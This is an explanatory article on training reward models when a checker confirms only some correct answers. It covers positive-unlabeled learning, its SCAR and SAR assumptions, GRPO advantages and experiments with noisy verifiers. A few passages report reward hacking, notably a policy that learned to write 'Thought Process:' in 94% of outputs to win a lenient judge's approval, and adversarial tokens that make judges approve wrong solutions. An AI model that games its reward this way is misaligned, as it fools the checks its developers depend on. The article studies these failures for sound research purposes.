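# Training reward models from trusted positives and unlabeled outputs

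## Confirmed answers, unconfirmed answers and the learning problem they pose

Developers train language models on mathematics largely by checking final answers automatically. A math checker compares the answer at the end of a model's output with a stored reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the reference is 1/3, a rule-based checker may reject the equally correct answer 12/36 because its rules for reading and comparing fractions are brittle. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* to introduce the problem of unreliable checkers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) ran 2,062 unreduced fractions through four checker configurations. Two rejected all of them (neither claims to handle such fractions), one accepted all of them, and one returned no verdict on any. *TinyV*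 (2025) lists other pairs that can cause the same problem, such as 3,14 where the reference has 3.14, or (−p² + 1)/3 where it has (1 − p²)/3.

So a verdict of 1 from such a checker is strong evidence that an answer is right, but a verdict of 0 is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. Human review often has the same asymmetry. A reviewer approves the proofs they managed to follow, and the rest include both bad proofs and good ones they had no time to check.

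A *checker* is any rule, program, model or person that confirms some outputs as correct; many papers call it a "verifier". An output that the checker accepts is *confirmed*, and every other output is *unconfirmed*. A correct but unconfirmed output is a *hidden positive*. A checker's *precision* is the share of confirmed outputs that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of correct outputs that it confirms. The checker that rejects 12/36 may have perfect precision, but its recall is below 100%.

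*Positive-unlabeled learning*, or PU learning, means learning to tell two classes apart using labeled examples of one and an unlabeled mixture of both. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) traces the term to the early 2000s and gives medical records as a typical case. A record lists diagnosed diseases, but a patient with no diabetes entry may well have undiagnosed diabetes. Confirmed outputs correspond to the diagnosed patients, and unconfirmed outputs to all other patients.

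### What a reward model does with the labels

A *reward model* is a model that scores outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. The model that produces the outputs is the *policy*. In the common design that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, the developer takes a language model and adds a small final layer that turns its internal state into a number. Many reward models learn from pairs of outputs in which a person preferred one to the other. For reasoning tasks there is also the outcome reward model, which learns from outputs with right-or-wrong labels. In its simplest form, training minimizes

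loss = −[t · log p̂ + (1 − t) · log(1 − p̂)],

where p̂ is the model's predicted probability that the output is correct, and t is the label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A confirmed output fits into this formula without trouble, with t = 1. An unconfirmed output does not, because the formula needs a value for t and the checker has supplied no reliable one.

Much training uses a checker's verdicts directly as rewards. But a checker of this kind needs a reference answer for every question, and some checks, such as a person reading a long proof, take a lot of time. A reward model can score outputs that nobody has checked. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) distinguishes the reward model, which returns a real number, from the verifier, which returns 0 or 1, and links them through the probability that an output with a given score will pass the verifier. The paper defines correctness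 as passing. When a checker misses correct answers, however, the probability of passing can differ from the probability of being correct, and a reward model that predicts one very well may predict the other poorly.

The policy learns from the scores by reinforcement learning. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt the policy samples a group of G outputs, and each output i gets a reward rᵢ from a checker or a reward model. The method then computes a *group-normalized advantage*,

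Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

which is the output's reward minus the mean of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. With rewards of 0 and 1 the formula depends only on the share q of outputs in the group that received a 1, the setting in which *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes it. An output with reward 1 gets the advantage √((1 − q)/q), and an output with reward 0 gets −√(q/(1 − q)).

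If four outputs in a group of eight are correct, three ending in 1/3 and one in 12/36, rewards that tracked correctness would give each correct output an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the checker misses the 12/36, then q is 3/8, the three confirmed outputs get about +1.29, and the other five get about −0.77. The hidden positive is among those five, so the update pushes the policy away from it as hard as from the wrong answers.

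If all outputs in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, the group gives no gradient. The policy therefore learns nothing from a hard question whose only correct output is a hidden positive. Adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. So an error that lowers every score in a group by the same amount has no effect, while one that lowers only some of the scores changes the advantages.

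### Correctness, confirmation and propensity

The PU literature has a compact notation for all this. Let x stand for an output together with its prompt, or for whatever features of them a model can observe. Let y be 1 if the output is truly correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let s be 1 if the checker confirmed it and 0 if not. The training data contain x and s; y is missing, except that s = 1 implies y = 1 when the checker never confirms a wrong output. Three probabilities connect these quantities:

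- p(x) = P(y = 1 | x), the probability that an output with features x is correct. A reward model ought to estimate this.
- e(x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x), the probability that a correct output with features x gets confirmed. Bekker and Davis call it the *propensity score*.
- g(x) = P(s = 1 | x), the probability that an output with features x gets confirmed, whether or not it is correct.

An output can get confirmed in two ways, by being correct and passing or by being wrong and passing anyway. Adding the two gives

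g(x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x) · p(x) + P(s = 1 | y = 0, x) · (1 − p(x)).

If the checker confirms no wrong outputs, the last term is zero, and

g(x) = e(x) · p(x).

The probability that an output is confirmed equals the probability that it is correct times the probability that a correct output of that kind is confirmed. Almost everything that follows depends on this identity, which is exact only at perfect precision, when no wrong output is ever confirmed. Rule-based math checkers come close to that. Language models acting as judges are less reliable, and Cai and colleagues point out that superficial cues or even a single adversarial token can make them approve a wrong solution.

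A computer program returns the same verdict on the same string every time, so its propensity for one exact string and one reference answer is either 0 or 1. Intermediate values appear when x describes a class of outputs, such as "answers in unusual form", only some of which pass.

With enough data, g(x) can be estimated because x and s are both recorded, but p and e are never observed separately. Suppose the checker confirms 10% of the outputs of some kind. Half of the outputs might be correct, with each correct one having a 20% chance of passing, or only a tenth might be correct, with all of those passing. The records would look the same in both cases. Without further information, g(x) implies only that p(x) lies between g(x) and 1, which is little help when g(x) is 0.10. Running the same checker on more outputs does not narrow this range. Bekker and Davis therefore hold that learning from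 such data requires an assumption about how the labels came about or how the two classes differ.

### Two assumptions about which correct outputs get confirmed

The strong assumption is that confirmed outputs are *selected completely at random* (SCAR). In words, every correct output has the same chance of confirmation, whatever it looks like. In symbols,

e(x) = c for every x,

where c = P(s = 1 | y = 1) is the average propensity over correct outputs. This c is also the checker's recall, under another name. SCAR turns the identity into g(x) = c · p(x), so that p(x) = g(x)/c, and one unknown number replaces an unknown function. Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski (2026), in *PU classification under Non-SCAR*, put the popularity of SCAR-based methods down to this simple relationship.

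The weaker assumption is *selected at random* (SAR), under which the propensity may vary from output to output but depends only on the observed features:

P(s = 1 | y = 1, x) = e(x).

The names are easy to misread, since under SAR the selection can be heavily skewed. Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski illustrate it with customers who leave positive ratings. The most active customers leave them more often, so the satisfied customers on record are not typical of satisfied customers in general. Bekker and Davis express the skew as a formula. If f₊(x) is the distribution of correct outputs, the distribution of confirmed outputs is

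f_confirmed(x) = (e(x)/c) · f₊(x).

Compared with the correct outputs, the confirmed ones contain too many of the kinds with above-average propensity and too few of the kinds with below-average propensity. Each kind's share changes by a factor of e(x)/c. Under SCAR this factor is 1 everywhere, so the confirmed outputs are a fair sample of the correct ones.

The fractions at the start already violate SCAR, because both answers are correct but a checker that passes 1/3 and fails 12/36 gives them different propensities. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) observes that under selective labeling in general, g(x) can be small even where p(x) is large, as it can be here. Whether SAR holds is harder to say, because that depends on what x includes. A checker compares the output with a reference, so 12/36 would pass if the reference were also 12/36. If the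 form of the reference varies in a way that can't be inferred from the prompt or the output, the verdict depends on information that the reward model is not given.

### One pool or two samples

PU data arise in two ways, and formulas made for one can fail on the other.

In the *single-training-set* scheme, all examples come from one pool, and some of the positives are labeled. A checker produces this kind of data when it confirms some of the outputs in a batch from the policy and leaves the rest unlabeled. *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk, 2023) compares the scheme to a poll that asks a random group of people whether they text while driving. Those who say yes are positives, while those who say no include both positives and negatives.

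The *case-control* scheme uses two separate samples, one containing only positives and one drawn from the whole population, such as a register of patients with some disease and a database of the general public. Early work on reward learning used this scheme. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) took its positives from experiences with reward annotations and its unlabeled data from the agent's own behavior, out of concern that a policy will exploit errors in a learned reward. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) trained a reward model on successful trajectories and a separate unlabeled set, with a loss that needs no labeled failures but does need the share of successes, which the paper simply set to 0.5. A present-day version would pair expert-written solutions with a fresh batch of policy outputs.

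The difference lies in the unlabeled part. Write π for the *class prior*, the share of all outputs that are correct. In the case-control scheme the unlabeled sample mirrors the population, so a share π of it is correct. In the one-pool scheme the checker has already taken many of the correct outputs out. Out of the whole pool, a fraction πc is correct and confirmed, which leaves a fraction π − πc = π(1 − c) that is correct and unconfirmed. The unconfirmed outputs as a whole make up 1 − πc of the pool. The correct share among them is therefore

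π(1 − c) / (1 − πc),

which is never larger than π. This holds with or without SCAR, since it uses only the average propensity. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk plot the case π = 0.5 for three values of c. At c = 0.1 the formula gives 47%, and the unlabeled data look almost the same under both schemes. At c = 0.5 it gives 33%. At c = 0.9 it gives 9%, and the positives have nearly vanished from the unlabeled part. In their experiments, the gap between methods designed for the two schemes was widest when half or more of the positives carried labels. A decent checker will usually be in that range, so a developer who takes a standard case-control formula and feeds it the unconfirmed outputs as if they were a sample of everything is making the mistake where it costs most.

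### A running example

In an example with invented figures, a policy produces 1,000 outputs, 600 with the final answer in standard form and 400 with it in some unusual form. Half of each group is correct. The checker confirms 90% of the correct standard answers, 20% of the correct unusual answers, and no wrong answers.

| | Standard form | Unusual form | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
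| Correct | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Confirmed | 270 | 40 | 310 |
| Hidden positives | 30 | 160 | 190 |
| Wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of being correct, p | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Propensity, e | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Chance of confirmation, g | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Correct share of the unconfirmed | 9% | 44% | 28% |

The checker's precision is 100% and its recall is 310/500, or 62%. Of the 690 unconfirmed outputs, 190 are correct, or about 28%, which matches the formula's result of 0.5 × 0.38 / 0.69. In this example, standard and nonstandard answers are equally likely to be correct, but the checker is four and a half times as likely to confirm a standard one. Standard answers make up 60% of the correct outputs and 87% of the confirmed ones.

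A developer sees only how many outputs of each form are in this table and how many were confirmed. The confirmed outputs are 270 of 600 for one form and 40 of 400 for the other, and the developer has to decide what to do with the 690 unconfirmed outputs.

There are five ways to treat unconfirmed outputs. The simplest is to count them all as wrong, which Bekker and Davis call the most naive assumption. A developer who accepts SCAR can correct for the hidden positives with a single rate for every kind of output. One who doubts SCAR can try to model the propensity, estimating which correct answers the checker tends to confirm. A developer can also set the unconfirmed outputs aside and train on confirmed answers against wrong answers constructed for the purpose. Finally, a second checker can re-check some of the unconfirmed outputs, as Cai and colleagues do by running a lightweight language model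 on outputs the rules rejected.

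## Counting every unconfirmed output as wrong

Counting every unconfirmed output as wrong means setting t = 0 and training as usual. It is also the default in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which trains directly on a checker's verdicts. In the running example, this labels 190 correct outputs as wrong, out of 690 unconfirmed ones. Still, there are good arguments for it, and most experiments on reward errors seem at first to support it.

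### A constant miss rate does not change the ranking

A reward model that learns from these labels learns to predict confirmation. Among outputs with features x, a share g(x) has the label 1, so the average loss is

−[g(x) · log p̂ + (1 − g(x)) · log(1 − p̂)],

which is smallest at p̂ = g(x). Under SCAR that equals c · p(x). Every score is too low by the same factor, and outputs that are more likely to be correct still score higher. A developer who samples sixteen outputs and keeps the one with the highest score keeps the same one that perfect estimates of p(x) would have picked. GRPO is no worse off either, since the common factor c cancels out of the advantages.

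The error matters only when someone reads the scores as probabilities. At c = 0.62, an output with an 80% chance of being correct scores just under 0.5, so a filter that keeps everything above 0.5 would discard it. A developer who believes SCAR holds and needs only a ranking has no reason to correct the scores.

### Random errors shrink the learning signal

A similar argument covers raw verdicts, even from checkers that sometimes accept wrong outputs. Let r* be the reward that a perfect checker would give and r̃ the reward that the actual checker gives. Write ρ⁺ for the chance that the checker accepts a wrong output and ρ⁻ for the chance that it rejects a correct one, so that ρ⁻ = 1 − c. Gupta and Joshi call an error *random* if, once it is known whether the output is correct, nothing else about the question or the output affects the chance of an error. A correct output then has an expected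 reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one an expected reward of ρ⁺. One formula covers both:

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r*.

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant ρ⁺. What remains is the true reward multiplied by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

a quantity called *Youden's index*. It equals the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often has J = 0. If a checker never confirms a wrong output, J is simply its recall, which is 0.62 in the running example and can never be negative. However many correct answers such a checker misses at random, the expected update still points the right way as long as it confirms some.

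GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which restores a little of the signal. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the expected advantage of a correct output exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards with errors included. If half the outputs are correct, a perfect checker gives a gap of 1/0.5 = 2. The running example's checker misses 38% of the correct answers. If those misses were random, its gap would be 0.62/0.46, or about 1.34, which is a third smaller.

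From this gap they derive how the share b of wrong outputs to a prompt changes during training. In its simplest form,

db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive while b lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong outputs die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate": random errors slow the learning without changing where it ends, and at J = 0.5 they expect training to take roughly twice as many steps. The result has two conditions. The policy must produce some correct outputs to begin with, and there must be no KL penalty, a common training term that holds the policy close to its starting point. With the penalty, the same equations settle at a share of wrong outputs that depends on J, so errors lower the final accuracy too.

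### What the experiments varied

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 problems with groups of eight outputs and no KL penalty. They took the true verdicts from unit tests and flipped them independently at chosen rates. The table gives average accuracy on 594 held-out problems over five runs of 1,410 steps each. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems.

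| J | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect. Even a checker that rejected 70% of the correct programs produced a gain of 3.2 points. But no run with checker errors matched the error-free run, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether longer training would have closed the gap.

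In the two rows at J = 0.3, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, which is another argument for the default. Any method that gives hidden positives some credit will probably also credit some wrong outputs, so if false acceptances are the worse error, it may be better to leave the hidden positives at 0.

The evidence here is a difference of 1.4 points, for one model at one value of J. The formula J/σ explains this difference better than the late-training result the paper connects it with, in which the remaining error shrinks like 1/t² if there are no false rejections and like 1/t if there are some. That result would favor the checker with false acceptances, which did worse. When 12.8% of outputs are correct, σ is 0.19 for the checker that only rejects too much and 0.44 for the one that only accepts too much, so the advantage gaps are about 1.6 and 0.7. For actual groups of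 eight, the difference between the gaps is smaller, roughly 0.75 against 0.60, but it has the same sign. The gaps are equal at 50% correct, and above 50% the order reverses. By this theory, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections on hard problems and less on easy ones.

A better reason to fear false acceptances is that a policy can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that approved outputs with stock reasoning openers, and a policy that ended up writing "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. This doesn't always happen. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three model families on unit tests that let some wrong programs through, and the share of such programs did not grow. Still, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs.

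For mathematics, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems using PPO, an older method in which a second model estimates the advantages. They flipped the verdict on every output for a random share of questions. With 40% of questions flipped, which makes J 0.2, accuracy on the MATH-500 test still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, against 75.9% with no flips. Training collapsed at 50%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 0 with 30% flipped, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

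Another experiment by Lv and colleagues makes the Qwen result less impressive. They rewarded the same model for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking the answer, and it peaked at 70.2%. If a reward that ignores correctness does nearly as well, a good score under 40% flips is weak evidence that the policy can learn what is correct from a bad checker. Training may mostly have brought out abilities the model already had. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar split under spurious rewards. Qwen2.5-7B held up reasonably well on mathematics, while Llama3.1-8B gained nothing meaningful.

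Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they thought that flipping single outputs would only slow training down. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found single flips more harmful. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems and flipped 10% of verdicts in different patterns. The best validation score was 0.900 without flips, 0.891 when whole groups were flipped and 0.864 when single outputs were flipped. A possible reason is that flipping a whole group reverses all its advantages, so if this happens with probability f, the average advantage is still (1 − 2f) times the clean one, whereas single flips scramble the order within the group. A checker that wrongly rejects 12/36 in a group that also contains 1/3 makes an error on a single output, which is the more harmful kind in this experiment.

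Their main result, however, concerns whole groups. Flip rates up to 20% lower the score by less than one point, and a rate of 30% lowers it by about two, although the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. A judge with 30 billion parameters gave a best score of 0.871, and one with 4 billion gave 0.704. Both judges had recall above 90% on the outputs they graded, but the smaller one had lower precision. This fits the view that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections, but each judge had only one run, and the judges differ in more than precision.

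In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions without injecting errors into the rewards. Twelve language models of varying quality served as candidate judges for the training rewards, and three frontier models then graded the trained policies. Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, gave results within about one point of the best judge on average, and its grading cost 98.8% less than the frontier models'. Agreement with the frontier models was only a rough guide to a judge's usefulness. Qwen3 8B agreed with them fairly well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.76), yet policies trained on its grades scored below their untrained baseline. The study measures agreement with other models and does not identify which errors did the harm, so it can't show whether hidden positives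 matter.

Of these four studies, only *Rate or Fate?* tested random errors alone. Lv and colleagues and Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye mainly tested random flips, with some runs using the natural errors of reward models or judges, while *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* used natural errors throughout. None of the four isolated the effect of a checker that keeps rejecting one kind of correct answer. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye say that their injected noise does not model such persistent blind spots.

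Errors with a pattern can do more damage than random ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained on wrong reference answers and measured accuracy 8–10% lower than training on clean data, and no better than rewarding the format alone. Gupta and Joshi resolve the apparent conflict by noting that these wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so the errors were not random.

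### When the checker misses one kind of answer more than another

The misses in the running example are also systematic, with propensities of 0.90 for standard answers and 0.20 for unusual ones. If every unconfirmed output is labeled wrong, the reward model learns to score standard answers 0.45 and unusual ones 0.10, even though half of each kind are correct. More data of the same kind makes these scores more precise but does not correct the bias.

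A reward model that uses more than the form of an answer has the same problem. Suppose it also distinguishes better-reasoned outputs from worse ones, while the propensities stay at 0.90 and 0.20. An unusual answer that is certain to be correct then scores 0.20 and ranks below a standard answer with a 23% chance of being correct, which scores 0.21.

Group normalization doesn't correct the bias. In a group of ten outputs, six standard and four unusual, each with a 50% chance of being correct, accurate scores would all be equal and give no update. The learned scores give the standard outputs an advantage of +0.82 and the unusual ones −1.22. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the bias doesn't matter here. Scores of 0.450 and 0.449 would produce the same advantages.

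Using the raw verdicts instead of a reward model avoids part of this, since the wrong standard answers then get 0. But a correct unusual answer has an expected reward of only 0.20, while the average over all outputs is 0.31. Its expected advantage is therefore negative, about −0.24 by the formula for large groups, and training lowers its probability on average, even though the overall J of 0.62 looks safe. This could not happen under SCAR, where every correct output has an expected reward of c, above the average of πc. When propensities differ, training lowers the probability of every kind of correct output whose propensity is below πc. If the propensities stay fixed, that threshold rises as the policy improves.

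Users lose nothing if the bias against unusual outputs only makes the policy write 1/3 instead of 12/36. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that even training with a perfect checker narrows the policy to whichever type of correct output was most common at the start, so some of the variety would disappear anyway. The bias is more serious when an answer's form is linked to its substance, as when a reviewer can follow one method of proof but not another. Gupta and Joshi report a controlled experiment in which false rejections across a whole domain made training plateau.

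### How much a policy learns from the outputs it is penalized for

Mislabeled zeros could influence the policy substantially, because penalties alone can produce most of the improvement from training. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems in several ways. One version learned only from outputs that passed the check, and another only from outputs that failed, each of which received a penalty of −1. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test for a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

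| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Failed outputs only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Passed outputs only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |

The version trained only on failed outputs, with no reward for correct answers, scored within a point of both full methods on one attempt and beat them on 256 attempts. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 94.0% on a single attempt, compared with 93.9% for GRPO. Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results by using both rewards and penalties but cutting the weight of the rewards to a tenth. With penalties alone, performance declined noticeably after several hundred steps.

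They explain this with the gradient. When the policy is penalized for a token it wrote with probability π_y, the update lowers that token's raw score in proportion to π_y(1 − π_y) and raises the score of every other token v in proportion to π_v · π_y. The lost probability therefore goes mostly to tokens that were already likely. If those tokens are good and the penalized one was a mistake, the policy improves.

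This calculation doesn't depend on whether the output was really wrong. Suppose a policy's final answer is a single token, and the policy gives probability 0.5 to 1/3, 0.2 to the equally correct 12/36 and 0.3 to the wrong answer 1/4. It writes 12/36 and gets a penalty. To first order, about 82% of the probability that 12/36 loses goes to 1/3 and 18% goes to 1/4, so the total probability of a correct answer falls slightly. On a harder question, where the most likely alternatives are wrong, most of the lost probability would go to wrong answers.

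Hidden positives also remove one of the method's advantages. Zhu and colleagues point out that the penalties stop once the policy no longer makes mistakes, which protects what it has learned. If the checker misses some correct answers, the penalties continue for as long as the policy writes such answers. These answers also make up a larger share of the penalized outputs as the policy improves. By the formula π(1 − c)/(1 − πc), with c at 0.62, hidden positives make up 28% of the unconfirmed outputs when half of all outputs are correct, and 77% when 90% are correct.

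Zhu and colleagues treated the checker's verdicts as the truth and did not vary the number of hidden positives, so they did not measure the harm in these examples, which follows from the gradient. *TinyV* improved accuracy by re-checking rejected answers, which is more direct evidence that penalizing correct outputs is harmful.

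## Correcting for hidden positives with a single rate

Under SCAR, counting every unconfirmed output as wrong multiplies every score by the checker's recall c, so a single number is enough to correct them. A developer can rescale the scores after training or build the correction into the loss. Both methods need c or the class prior π. In a single pool, either can be computed from the other, because c = P(s = 1)/π. In the running example, c = 0.31/0.5 = 0.62.

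### Dividing the scores by the checker's recall

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that p(x) = g(x)/c under SCAR. To find c, they train a model g to predict confirmation and average its scores over held-out confirmed examples. They reason that a confirmed example is certainly positive, so p(x) = 1 and g(x) = c.

That step is valid only if the two classes do not overlap. A confirmed output is certainly correct, but p(x) is the share of correct outputs among all outputs with the same features, and it can be well below 1. In general, SCAR gives

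E[g(x) | s = 1] = c · E[p(x) | s = 1],

so the estimate is too low by a factor equal to the average p(x) of the confirmed outputs. Suppose the running example's checker missed answers at random and the reward model could see only the form of an answer. Then g would be 0.31 everywhere, the estimate of c would be 0.31 instead of 0.62, and after the division every output would have a score of 1. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, call the no-overlap assumption unrealistic.

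The assumption that right and wrong answers don't overlap is closer to true for mathematics than for most data. The text of a question and an answer determines whether the answer is right, so a perfect classifier would find no overlap. But reward models are imperfect, and the worse one is at telling right answers from wrong ones, the further this estimate of c falls below the true value.

Elkan and Noto tested their method on data that suited it. They used 2,453 protein records from a specialized database as positives and 4,906 records from a general database as unlabeled examples. In earlier work, they had manually identified 348 positives among the unlabeled records. The classes barely overlapped (a random positive outscored a random negative about 99% of the time), and every estimate of c came within 0.15% of the true value, 0.876. Dividing the model's scores by the estimate and using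 a threshold of 0.5 gave an accuracy of 95.0%, compared with 96.0% for a model trained on the true labels.

A variant of the method did better, with 95.7%. It enters each unlabeled example into training twice, once as a positive with weight w(x) and once as a negative with weight 1 − w(x), where

w(x) = ((1 − c)/c) · g(x)/(1 − g(x))

is the probability, under SCAR, that an unlabeled example is positive. The running example violates SCAR, and there the weights go badly wrong even if the developer knows that c is 0.62. They come out at 0.50 for unconfirmed standard answers and 0.07 for unconfirmed unusual ones, while the true shares of correct answers are 9% and 44%. Added up over all 690 unconfirmed outputs, the weights give exactly 190, the right number of hidden positives. But about 165 of the 190 land among the standard answers, where there are really only 30.

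### A loss that needs no wrong examples

In 2014 and 2015 du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama published a correction that works inside the loss, and it is the basis of most later methods. Write ℓ(f, +) for the loss of a scoring function f on an output treated as correct, and ℓ(f, −) for its loss on an output treated as wrong. Let E_P, E_N and E_U be averages over correct outputs, wrong outputs and all outputs. With full labels, the expected loss, or *risk*, would be

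R(f) = πE_P[ℓ(f, +)] + (1 − π)E_N[ℓ(f, −)].

The developer has no verified wrong outputs, so E_N is unavailable. But all outputs together are a mixture of a share π of correct ones and a share 1 − π of wrong ones, which means that

E_U[ℓ(f, −)] = πE_P[ℓ(f, −)] + (1 − π)E_N[ℓ(f, −)].

Solving for the last term and substituting it into the risk gives

R(f) = πE_P[ℓ(f, +)] + E_U[ℓ(f, −)] − πE_P[ℓ(f, −)].

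The developer can estimate every average here, as long as the confirmed outputs are a fair sample of the correct ones, which is the SCAR assumption. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that for any fixed f it is right on average.

In the running example, E_U treats all 1,000 outputs as wrong, including the 500 correct ones. The subtracted term removes the loss this adds for those 500, using the 310 confirmed outputs to represent them, so each confirmed output counts 500/310 = 1.61 times. In total, each confirmed output enters the loss 1.61 times as correct and 1 − 1.61 = −0.61 times as wrong. Each unconfirmed output enters once as wrong.

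This can be better than having some labeled negatives. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that the error bound for PU learning is tighter than the one for ordinary supervised learning when

π/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − π)/√n_N,

where n_P, n_U and n_N are the numbers of positive, unlabeled and negative examples. With π = 0.5, 100 positives and 59,900 unlabeled examples, the left side is about 0.054. The right side is 0.071 for 50 negatives, so the unlabeled data are worth more than the negatives. Policies produce unlabeled outputs very cheaply, which makes this attractive for reward models. The result needs a model that is not too flexible, however, and reward models are neural networks with billions of parameters.

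### Why flexible models drive the estimate below zero

The −0.61 coefficient lets a model lower the estimated risk by increasing the loss that a confirmed output would have if it were counted as wrong. The usual logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the estimate can fall indefinitely. On fresh data, the losses on similar unconfirmed outputs would cancel this reduction, but a flexible model can avoid those losses in training by memorizing which outputs the checker confirmed.

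Suppose a model gives each of the 310 confirmed outputs a score of 0.999 and each of the 690 unconfirmed ones 0.001. The estimated risk is about −1.31, which is lower than the zero loss of a perfect model. With the true labels, the average loss would be about +1.31, because the model scores 190 correct outputs at 0.001.

Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small neural network to separate even from odd handwritten digits. They used 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits, and the network had about 500 times as many parameters as labeled examples. The training risk became negative while the test risk rose. This happened with a bounded loss, so bounding the loss is not enough to prevent it.

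Their remedy uses the fact that the last two terms of the risk stand for (1 − π)E_N[ℓ(f, −)], which can't be negative. They replace the estimate with

πE_P[ℓ(f, +)] + max{0, E_U[ℓ(f, −)] − πE_P[ℓ(f, −)]}.

For the memorizing model above, the second part is −1.31 before the clamp and 0 after it. During training, if the second part falls below a set tolerance on a batch, the update moves in the opposite direction and undoes some of the overfitting. On the digits, this *non-negative* risk gave the lowest test risk of the methods compared, including a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits. The clamp can only raise the estimate, so it introduces an upward bias, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. Newer methods build on the non-negative risk, including the one for rare positives in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026).

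### Estimating the share of correct outputs

Both forms of the risk contain π, which most papers treat as known. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-Unlabeled Data* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) does too, and also assumes that the labeled positives are representative of all positives, but it notes that π can be estimated.

Estimating it takes a further assumption, even under SCAR. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) has a short argument for this. Let f, f₊ and f₋ now be the distributions of all outputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs, so that f = πf₊ + (1 − π)f₋. For any number a between 0 and 1, it is also true that

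f = aπf₊ + (1 − aπ)f₋′,

where f₋′ mixes the wrong outputs with the correct ones that the smaller first term has left out. So the same data fit a policy that is right half the time, and also a policy that is right a quarter of the time and makes many mistakes that look just like correct answers.

The usual solution is to assume *irreducibility*, which means that the distribution of wrong outputs is not itself a mixture containing the distribution of correct ones. This rules out every f₋′ above, so the true π is the largest weight f₊ can have in a mixture equal to f. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) explains that π is then the smallest value of the ratio f(x)/f₊(x). Many guarantees need a stronger condition, the existence of an *anchor set*, which is a region where correct outputs occur and wrong ones do not. For a reward model, that would be a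 kind of output the model can identify as certainly correct.

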